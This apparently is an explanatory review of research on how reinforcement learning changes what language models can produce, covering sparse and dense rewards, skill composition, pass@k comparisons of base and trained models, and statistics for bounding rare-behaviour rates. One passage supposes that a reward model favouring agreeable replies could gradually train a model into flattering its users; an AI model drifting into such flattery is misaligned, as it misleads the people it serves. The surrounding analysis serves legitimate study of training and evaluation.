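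The likely cause is a shortage of successes to reinforce. In a batch of eight responses, a behaviour with a rate of 3.52% appears at least once about 25% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.31% only about 2.5% of the time. Even Qwen2-7B improved little for about 40 training steps before its success rate rose sharply. When successes are this scarce, one lucky early batch can make a large difference, which may be why starting rates as close as 0.48% and 0.31% led to such different results. The table therefore doesn't establish a threshold below which sparse rewards fail. The models also differ in size and pretraining, not only in starting rate.

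Comparing versions of the same model is more informative, but supervised training changes more than the probability being studied. Training on film dialogue probably makes a model more likely to answer with a short line of dialogue, which itself helps with this task. Training a model away from one sentence can also damage its other output. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 samples, so a measured rate of 0.00% doesn't mean the probability is zero.

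### Partial credit

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with their dense reward, which is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B and all the suppressed versions stayed at zero.

The dense reward barely distinguishes the exact quotation from a near miss. The quotation omits the apostrophe in "you're", so a response with the normal spelling is one edit away and earns 0.986. At β = 0.1, the 0.014 difference multiplies the odds of the exact version over the near miss by only about 1.16. This fits the finding that the raised version of Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one. The reward also gives little guidance far from the target. The quotation has 68 characters, so a response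 of 680 characters can't earn more than 0.1, whatever words it contains.

The second task was a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), which gives one set of 51 pairs and another of 67. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Clay and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested each version with 128 samples:

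| Version | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the unmodified model, these percentages correspond to 5, 13 and 118 correct answers. The difference between 5 and 13 is only weak evidence that the sparse reward helped, but the dense reward clearly helped.

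For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each response for five milestones, such as setting up a correct factorisation and subtracting the duplicate pair at the origin. Later milestones added more to the score, and all five together added 0.6. The exact answer scored 1, and an answer of 118, which results from not subtracting the duplicate pair, scored 0.6. Repetitive reasoning and a missing answer box reduced the score.

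Clay and colleagues' experiments show that partial credit can amplify a rare behaviour when training with a sparse reward makes little progress. They also conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the base model, but their successful runs don't establish this. The quotation started at 0.48% in Qwen3-1.7B, or about one in 208 samples, and the correct mathematics answer started at about one in 26. A thousand samples would almost certainly have contained examples of either, so both were within effective support at that budget. Every version with no observed successes before training still had none afterwards, with either reward.

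The mathematics reward also supplied a lot of information about the solution. Its milestones could only be written by someone who knew the method, the answer and the most likely mistake, so a developer who couldn't solve the problem could not have written this reward. Clay and colleagues describe the setup as idealised. The model still had to produce the steps itself, and some of its successful solutions followed different routes from the one in the supervised examples.

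With the dense reward, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the exact answer that earlier training had suppressed. A model would earn the same amount by always answering 118, or by reaching all five milestones and then giving some other wrong number. In either case, partial credit had restored much of the reasoning.

Clay and colleagues also replaced the reward with random numbers. Every response then has the same expected reward, so the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective is the unchanged base model, but training still changed the models. A version of OLMo 3 trained on 100 mathematics prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but lost only two or three percentage points on tests of general knowledge and instruction following. Training on 10,000 varied prompts lowered scores on all three kinds of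 test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved at mathematics after training with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts. Clay and colleagues explain that common responses receive random rewards more often, so training tends to reinforce what the model already does. A change in how often a behaviour occurs therefore does not prove that the reward favoured it.

### Skills that a model has never combined

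A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) sets up this situation with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after 9, so 8 becomes 1. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

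Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then ran the same reinforcement learning on each version, rewarding only solutions in which every step was correct. Qu measured success rates before and after reinforcement learning using 64 samples on each of 150 held-out problems. The rates after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
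|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

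In the fourth row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved a held-out problem in 9,600 attempts. Reinforcement learning then had no effect on the two Qwen models, while Gemma reached 47.6%.

Qu found in Gemma's training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six exactly once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 held-out attempts would contain no success about 64% of the time. The held-out result of zero was therefore quite likely, even though training had some successes to reinforce. The six prompts plausibly explain Gemma's improvement, but Qu found them only after seeing it, so the explanation still needs a planned test. The average of 47.6% could also combine very successful runs with failed ones.

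After 100 examples of the supplied combinations, both Qwen models that knew F and G began to solve some held-out problems, and reinforcement learning then raised their success rates by 27 to 39 percentage points. For the models trained first on F alone, 100 examples were too few, but 300 were enough.

Those last models had been trained on G only as part of combinations. When Qu tested them on G by itself, their accuracy was 1% or lower, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that a model can use only as part of a larger solution. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show whether testing separate skills predicts anything beyond what sampling complete solutions does.

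The average starting success rate can also be a poor predictor of the final rate. One version of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.5% to 39.9%, while another that started at 4.6% reached only 31.1%. The version that started lower had solved 14 of the 150 problems at least once, compared with 11 for the other, which may have given training more varied examples. With only three runs per version, the difference in final rates could also be due to chance.

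### Learning to compose functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways that were not shown in any solution it was given. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or reversing the characters, and gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16".

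Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. They gave the model each function's definition and had it write out its reasoning. They kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on the roughly 116,000 examples that remained. The model then had to recall what a function did from its name alone.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for producing the correct final string. Some runs used only single functions, and others included pairs, in which the output of one function becomes the input of the next. The test problems used functions that did not appear in reinforcement learning, although the model had learned all 25 in the first stage.

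After training only on single functions, the model solved about 90% of single-function problems, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. Including pairs in training raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from about 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had not trained on chains of either length.

The formula for the exact optimum doesn't predict this improvement, because it treats every prompt separately and the longer chains never appeared in training. The improvement came from changes to the network, which all prompts share. Yuan and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the model near its starting point.

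The effective support also grew. On chains of five functions, the trained model's advantage increased from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. Studies of released models often find that the advantage shrinks as attempts increase. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to benchmarks that the base model can already solve given enough attempts, where reinforcement learning provides little incentive to learn anything new.

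Before training, the model already solved about 5% of three-function problems. At that rate, a group of 16 responses contains at least one success 56% of the time. Success on pairs, which are easier, was presumably more common. The training samples could therefore include correct chaining of functions from the start, so these results don't show that training can create the ability from nothing.

For comparison, Yuan and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same pair problems, sampling new answers from the updated model in each round. This reached 15% on held-out pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three, while reinforcement learning on pairs reached 64% and 27%. Both methods take their training text from the model itself, so access to outside demonstrations can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning may do better because it also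 makes incorrect responses less likely, whereas the supervised method uses only correct ones. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the cause is hard to isolate.

An analysis of the errors supports the view that the model learned to handle chains. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the failures on three-function problems came from ignoring part of the chain. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, that error disappeared, and most failures came from mistakes within individual functions. Gemini-2.5-Pro classified the failures, so the exact shares depend on its judgement.

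Part of this ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model with basic training on both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on string chains alone raised its success rate to 35%. A model without basic Countdown training failed completely.

Other experiments found that models need to see some combinations of skills before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on chains of three to five parts when the supervised training had included two-part chains, but no improvement when it had included none, even though the model had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this finding is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

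Qu's experiments suggest how both results could be right. If a model already chains steps correctly on occasion, training can reinforce those cases, and if it almost never does, a few supplied examples can make correct chains common enough to appear. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of code may well compose new functions occasionally without any demonstration. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring the starting rates in both setups with the same sampling budget.

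There is less disagreement about training only on separate skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematics skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, and recommends prioritising such tasks.

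### Changing the mixture in pretraining

Researchers can set a behaviour's starting probability with supervised training just before reinforcement learning, or earlier, through pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly which texts each model had seen.

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models on data that included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM's solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1's put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2's use ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and tracked the share of each format by searching the responses for these features.

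The responses usually converged on one format, often within a single pass through the training questions, but not always on the format that was most common at the start. In a small model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, 28% of responses were initially in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the OpenMathInstruct1 format. The model soon wrote almost only TinyGSM solutions. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but the model switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 format and its overall accuracy suffered.

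This change is more extreme than the exact optimum would produce. With a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, the optimum for a given question multiplies the odds of one format over another by the ratio of their accuracies. If TinyGSM solutions were three times as likely to be correct, their share of the two formats would rise from 31% to 58%. Reaching 99% would require an accuracy ratio of about 220. In the model with eight copies, training favoured the less accurate format. A plausible explanation is that reinforcing one correct solution makes its whole format more likely on every question, so the model then produces more examples of that format to reinforce.

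Model size also affected the outcome. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections moved towards ordinary language, although that format was the rarest at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. A small model with the same pretraining moved towards TinyGSM. Neither the starting share nor the starting accuracy was enough to predict which format a model would move towards.

In the PPO runs, a stronger KL penalty preserved some variety in the small models' solutions. When the coefficient was raised from 0.001 to 0.01, a minority of solutions remained in ordinary language, and first-attempt accuracy was similar. Pass@64 stayed steady with the stronger penalty but fell slightly near the end of training with the weaker one. Removing the penalty gave about the same results as 0.001. With GRPO, the stronger penalty did not prevent one format from dominating.

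Zhao and colleagues also tried repeated supervised fine-tuning. Each round trained the original base model again on correct samples from the latest version. The formats shifted only a little, and one model that reached 60% accuracy with PPO was still below 45% after three rounds. They suspect that restarting from the base model preserved its original mixture of formats.

Training on GSM8K also improved the larger models' scores on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. Models pretrained with OpenMathInstruct2 gained about 10 percentage points, for example rising from 33.4% to 43.8%. A model pretrained with only TinyGSM for solved problems doubled its score from 4.8% to 9.6%. OpenMathInstruct2 contains synthetic problems similar to those in MATH-500, so the advantage of the models pretrained with it came at least partly from pretraining.

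### From controlled tasks to ordinary behaviours

Small synthetic tasks are good for isolating causes, and their results can be graded unambiguously. Qu applied identical reinforcement learning to two versions of a model that differed only in 100 supplied examples, so the examples were the obvious explanation for the different results. Released models rarely allow such a comparison, because their developers seldom publish the full training data.

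These experiments provide little evidence about the starting rate at which training fails. Most of the successful runs began with measured rates of at least 0.1%, and most of the failed runs began with no observed successes. Gemma's estimated rate of 1 in 21,000 is almost the only evidence from the wide range in between. The rate at which training fails would also depend on the number of responses per prompt, the length of training and how evenly the successes are spread over the prompts. A threshold measured on a two-operation puzzle could be wrong by orders of magnitude for a commercial model.

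Ordinary behaviours are also harder to define than a film quotation. A model that almost never produces one form of flattery may often produce others. Training away a single flattering sentence would create a suppressed version of the model in Clay and colleagues' sense, but might barely change how often it flatters its users.

Apart from the runs with random rewards, these experiments rewarded outputs the researchers wanted, such as a correct answer or a particular sentence. Partial credit can also arise by accident. If a reward model scores agreeable replies slightly higher, each step from politeness towards flattery may earn a little more reward, so that training gradually reaches a form of flattery that never appeared in the first samples.

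## Comparisons of base and trained models given many attempts

Developers sometimes release both a trained model and its base model. Outsiders can't vary the starting rates of these models, but they can give both the same problems, let each try up to k times, and compare pass@k as k grows. The trained model may have learned to solve new problems if it keeps its lead as k grows, but if the base model catches up, training may only have made existing solutions more frequent. Nearly all of these comparisons use problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

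### What the two curves measure

The usual procedure is to draw n responses per problem, count the correct ones, c, and estimate pass@k as the chance that a random k of the n responses include at least one correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One set of samples gives the whole curve. At the end of the curve, where k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any response was correct and 0 otherwise, so a single correct response can change it from 0 to 1.

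Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate from 50% to 95% on one and lowers it from 1% to 0.01% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but the base model is ahead from five attempts onwards, and at 256 attempts it leads by 96% to 51%. At 100,000 attempts, both models solve both problems almost every time. Solutions to the harder problem are still in the trained model's support, but they are too rare to appear reliably in 256 attempts.

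Perfect reweighting would not make the pass@k curves cross. With a right-or-wrong reward, the odds rule never lowers the success rate on any problem, so the exact optimum's pass@k is at least as high as the base model's at every k. If the curves really cross, training has lowered the success rate on some problems, even though nothing in the objective favours this. A likely cause is that all problems share one network. When the model almost never solves a problem, training has no successes on it to reinforce, but updates from easier problems still change how the model answers it.

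### Evidence that training narrows what a model can reach

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained directly from these base models by reinforcement learning. They drew 128 responses per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on some of the harder ones. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned.

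The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, two other trained models were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt, but the base models passed them with more attempts. Results for code and visual problems followed the same pattern.

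On the 30 AIME problems, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of LiveCodeBench coding problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model had solved, but it solved one that the starting model had not.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the results were more mixed than in the comparisons of released models. On 821 held-out competition problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, all six were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. After longer training with GRPO, for 450 steps, pass@256 on the competition problems had fallen to 63.9%, about 43 fewer problems solved than by the base model. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%,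 but pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%, which poor generalisation to new problems can't explain.

In the same runs, training fell far short of the best possible reweighting. A model that always solved the problems the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts would have a pass@1 of 69.1% on the held-out problems. The best of the six algorithms reached 28.1%.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own more typical responses. This suggests that the trained model's responses resemble text the base model tends to produce, but it doesn't establish that the base model would produce a given solution in a realistic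 number of attempts. A 1,000-token response with a perplexity of only 1.1 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹. The test also covered only two problems.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, made similar comparisons with far more attempts. They define a model's empirical support as the correct answers within its effective support, and they count all chains of reasoning that lead to the same verified answer as one. They drew up to 8,192 responses per problem in mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 elsewhere. Sorting the problems by which model solved them gives these counts:

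| Trained model | Both solved | Lost | Gained | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 attempts, mathematics only) | 761 | 104 | 83 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of both come from sampling noise. Suppose both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average. Each has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a run of that length, so the problem counts as lost 23% of the time and as gained 23% of the time. Because noise should produce about as many losses as gains, it could easily explain a split of 23 to 16 but not one of 175 to 48.

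The counts of lost and gained problems also depend on how many the starting model had already solved. ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems its starting model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it hadn't. AceReason-7B lost 2.0% and gained 4.4%. Wu and colleagues describe gains as rare exceptions, and they are rare as a share of all the problems the trained models solve. But the starting models had left few problems unsolved, and many of those were presumably very hard.

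A controlled comparison supports their view more strongly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of mathematics problems, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem over six benchmarks, the supervised model failed on 50 problems that the base model had solved and solved 101 that it hadn't. For the DAPO model, those numbers were 112 and 48. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. In both cases, the model that improved was trained on text that the base model didn't have to produce itself.

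### Sharpening a base model without training it

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, a sampling method might achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α above one and then renormalises.

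This is a form of exponential tilting in which the score is the response's own log probability and α − 1 replaces 1/β. With α at 4, the museum assistant would answer "At nine" 94% of the time and "At ten" 6% of the time, while "Not sure" would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20 million. The method favours probable responses whether or not they are correct.

Lowering the sampling temperature raises each next-token probability to a power, whereas the power distribution raises the probability of the whole response. Suppose one opening word leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the first word has a probability of 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or about 57%, under the power distribution. Under low-temperature sampling, it has a probability of 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31%. The power distribution accounts for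 the probabilities of the full responses that follow a word, which may help when a likely early step makes a good solution unlikely.

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly revising a draft. Their program picks a random point in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each. The program builds the response in blocks and revises the draft many times after adding each one.

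In tests with three models, this sampler nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on some tasks unlike those used in GRPO training, including the programming benchmark HumanEval. The sampler used no reward or answer checker. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster way to sample from the same distribution. This faster method matched or beat the revision method's accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

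These results show that base models can give correct answers much more often than ordinary sampling suggests. They don't establish that GRPO learns the power distribution, since very different distributions can have the same accuracy. Karan and Du's sampler clearly beat the GRPO models on pass@k for k > 1, which would not happen if the two distributions were the same.

### Evidence that training widens it

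Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who developed ProRL, argue that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning if training continues for long enough. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of this position, the base model catches up only in specialised areas where it was already well trained, and there is more to learn in other areas. Four of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, which re-examines the ProRL models with larger samples.

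The most promising tasks for ProRL came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, including some on which its starting model had appeared to fail. Part of that failure was due to formatting. For example, the starting model put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or wrote a repeated prime factor as a power when the grader expected a product. Wu and colleagues repaired such answers before grading, and the starting model then did nearly as well as ProRL on palindromes and some graph-colouring puzzles when given enough attempts. They designed the repairs mainly around the starting model's mistakes, which may have favoured it slightly.

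Gains remained on a few tasks, such as larger graph-colouring problems and puzzles that transform a row of coloured cells. On these tasks the starting model had a low pass@1, but its pass@k rose steadily with k. Wu and colleagues infer that the model could already perform the necessary steps but rarely combined them, which resembles the earlier experiments on combining separate skills. If so, training made a rare behaviour common, and in that sense expanded the effective support at ordinary sampling budgets.

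Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue for expansion by varying when reinforcement learning begins. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they separately ran reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

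Reinforcement learning applied directly to a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it greatly increased pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly reduced pass@32 while still improving pass@1. Bansal and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning only refined them. They conclude that the narrowing others have reported is largely an effect of the earlier supervised stage.

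This could explain some of Wu and colleagues' results, because ProRL, AceReason and Skywork all started from models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It fits Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments less well, because they trained pretrained models directly and the base models still caught up. Bansal and colleagues' results may not conflict with these, because they stopped at 32 attempts, before many of Yue and colleagues' curves cross. If every problem had a success rate of 2%, pass@32 would be 48%, but pass@256 would be over 99%.

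The expansion may also be smaller or less reliable than it looks, because some training runs from checkpoints before 10 billion tokens failed and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. In one failed run, pass@32 got worse, although the reward during training looked almost the same as in the successful run. They also tested the base checkpoints with eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models with none. The checkpoints did best with eight, so this probably doesn't exaggerate the gain, but the two curves come from different prompts.

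Direct reinforcement learning was less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain much more than enlarging the model to four billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem also gave better pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than reinforcement learning, so training on supplied text still let the model solve more problems within 8 or 32 attempts when the text was varied enough.

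Reweighting alone could explain an increase in pass@32, since the exact optimum raises pass@k at every k. Bansal and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow what a model can reach, but they don't show that it added responses with zero probability under the base model. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar pattern for factual questions. The trained models clearly led at up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Its explanation is that training makes facts the model already holds easier to recall and adds few new ones.

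### The role of the KL penalty

The KL penalty does not seem to be the only reason training can fail to reach new solutions. Yue and colleagues left it out of their main runs, and pass@256 still fell as training went on. When they added it in one comparison, with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same but pass@128 was much lower. They give no KL settings for the models that other groups had trained.

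With a coefficient β of 0.001, the KL penalty places almost no constraint on the exact optimum. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain requires 13.8 nats, for which the penalty is only 0.0138 in units of reward. The penalty can limit expansion when β is large, but its effect on pass@128 in Yue and colleagues' experiment must have come from how training proceeded, or from chance. Bansal and colleagues also used 0.001, and found expansion when they trained directly from pretraining checkpoints.

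ProRL combined a KL penalty with periodic resets, in which the current model replaces the reference model. If each stage reached its exact optimum before the reset, it would multiply the odds of success by exp(R/β), so m stages would have the same effect as one stage with β divided by m. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour would rise to 1 in 45,000 after one stage and 33% after two. Resets therefore let the model move much further from its original base than a single stage with the same β would, though the behaviour still has to appear in each stage's samples.

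Wu and colleagues offer a more general argument that doesn't depend on the KL penalty. A response with probability zero never appears in training, so they argue that it contributes nothing to the gradient and its probability stays at zero. In a real network the probability may not stay at zero, because updates on other responses change the shared weights and can raise the probability of a response that was never sampled.

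The paper also proves a version of the result for very small probabilities, under which a response can become more likely by at most a factor of exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the response length and K the number of updates. The paper treats any finite factor as negligible if the starting probability is low enough. But if ηTK is 10, the factor is about 485 million, which would allow a one-in-a-billion response to reach a probability of almost one half. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the scores at each token position separately, so it leaves out the effect of the weights they share.

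### Why pass@k is a weak test of support

Wu and colleagues' largest mathematics tests use 8,192 attempts, but even that many can't show that a probability is zero, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 44% chance of failing them all. Pass@k at 8,192 attempts indicates whether a model's chance of solving a problem is above or below about 1 in 8,192, and a different number of attempts would change that threshold. Unlike the coverage profile, pass@k also measures only success or failure. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that a correct solution can remain reachable while most of the probability goes to one wrong answer, which matters when taking a majority vote over many responses.

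Correct answers are more likely to be lucky guesses as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, and is almost certain to in 8,192. Models don't guess evenly, but a model that gives a wider range of answers has more chances to be right by accident, which can favour the base model. Wu and colleagues found that answers became less varied after training in every pair of base and trained models they examined, even when the choice of individual tokens became more random.

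To check whether rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 and the trained model on 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. On the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning on five of six problems, with a seventh unclear, and the trained model on four of six. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess, and the base model also overtook the trained model on code given enough attempts. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, but six or seven problems are too few to measure how much it adds at 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues graded only final answers, and they acknowledge that reinforcement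 learning looks better under a stricter measure that also requires correct reasoning.

Decoding settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Both groups sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some step, and the program applies temperature before top-p, as is usual. If the less likely token has a probability of 15%, temperature reduces it to about 5.3% and top-p keeps the token. If training lowers the probability to 14%, temperature reduces it to about 4.6% and top-p removes the token. Sampling then cannot produce a solution that depends on that token, although the model's probability for it has barely changed.

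Yue and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling from the full distribution would be a cleaner test of support but would also produce more incoherent text. Yue and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.6 partly because the base model did worse above 1.0.

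The prompt also affects the result. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, added general advice to some training prompts, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry. They then trained the model to give the resulting correct solutions without the advice. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised average first-attempt accuracy by 5.0% relative to ordinary DAPO. For a four-billion-parameter model, the advice had not increased the base model's pass@256, and the training gave no improvement. A solution that is missing under one prompt may be fairly common under another. Comparing the base model's pass@256 under both prompts takes little compute and can indicate, before training, whether a change of prompt is likely to help.

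### From small open models to frontier training

The largest model in these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most have 14 billion or fewer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a later replication on Qwen3-14B, reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It calls this "decisive" evidence that training sharpens a model without expanding it. But the pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 successes out of 30 problems, so on a test the size of the AIME the entire drop would be one problem.

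The algorithm may matter as much as the size of the model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K and tracked its success rate on each training problem. The rates moved towards 0 or 1 with GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, but stayed spread out and gradually rose with MaxRL, the paper's own method. MaxRL therefore left more problems with a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. Yue and colleagues had found only small differences among six algorithms, which did not include MaxRL.

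Frontier developers may train for much longer, on more varied tasks, and let models act and receive feedback over many turns. Yue and colleagues name continued scaling and repeated interaction with an environment as possible ways past the limit they describe, and Bansal and colleagues leave frontier scale as an open question. The points at which the curves cross in small open models are therefore a poor guide to a frontier model. The sampling arithmetic is the same for frontier models, and they must still sample a success before training can reward it directly.

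## How to design a held-out check for a rare behaviour

If an unwanted behaviour never appears in a test, its rate could still be above zero, just as a model that fails a mathematics problem 8,192 times could still have some chance of solving it. The test only puts an upper limit on the rate, and that limit depends on the number of responses, the choice of prompts and the accuracy of the grader.

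### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a developer draws N prompts independently from a stated population, samples one response to each, and grades them all without error. If the behaviour rate is p, the chance that no response shows the behaviour is (1 − p)^N. Let γ be the risk of false reassurance that the developer accepts, say 5%. A rate high enough to make (1 − p)^N smaller than γ would rarely produce a clean result, so the developer rules it out. Solving (1 − p)^N = γ gives the upper limit:

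upper limit = 1 − γ^(1/N)

For small rates, this limit is close to ln(1/γ)/N. With γ at 5%, ln 20 is about 3, so the limit is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. A set of 2,995 responses with no instances of the behaviour puts the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Putting it below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 such responses, and below 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. The 95% is how often the procedure gives a true limit, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below that limit.

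Small tests usually miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses, a set of 1,000 responses has only a 9.5% chance of containing it. A service that produces ten million responses a day would show it about 1,000 times a day.

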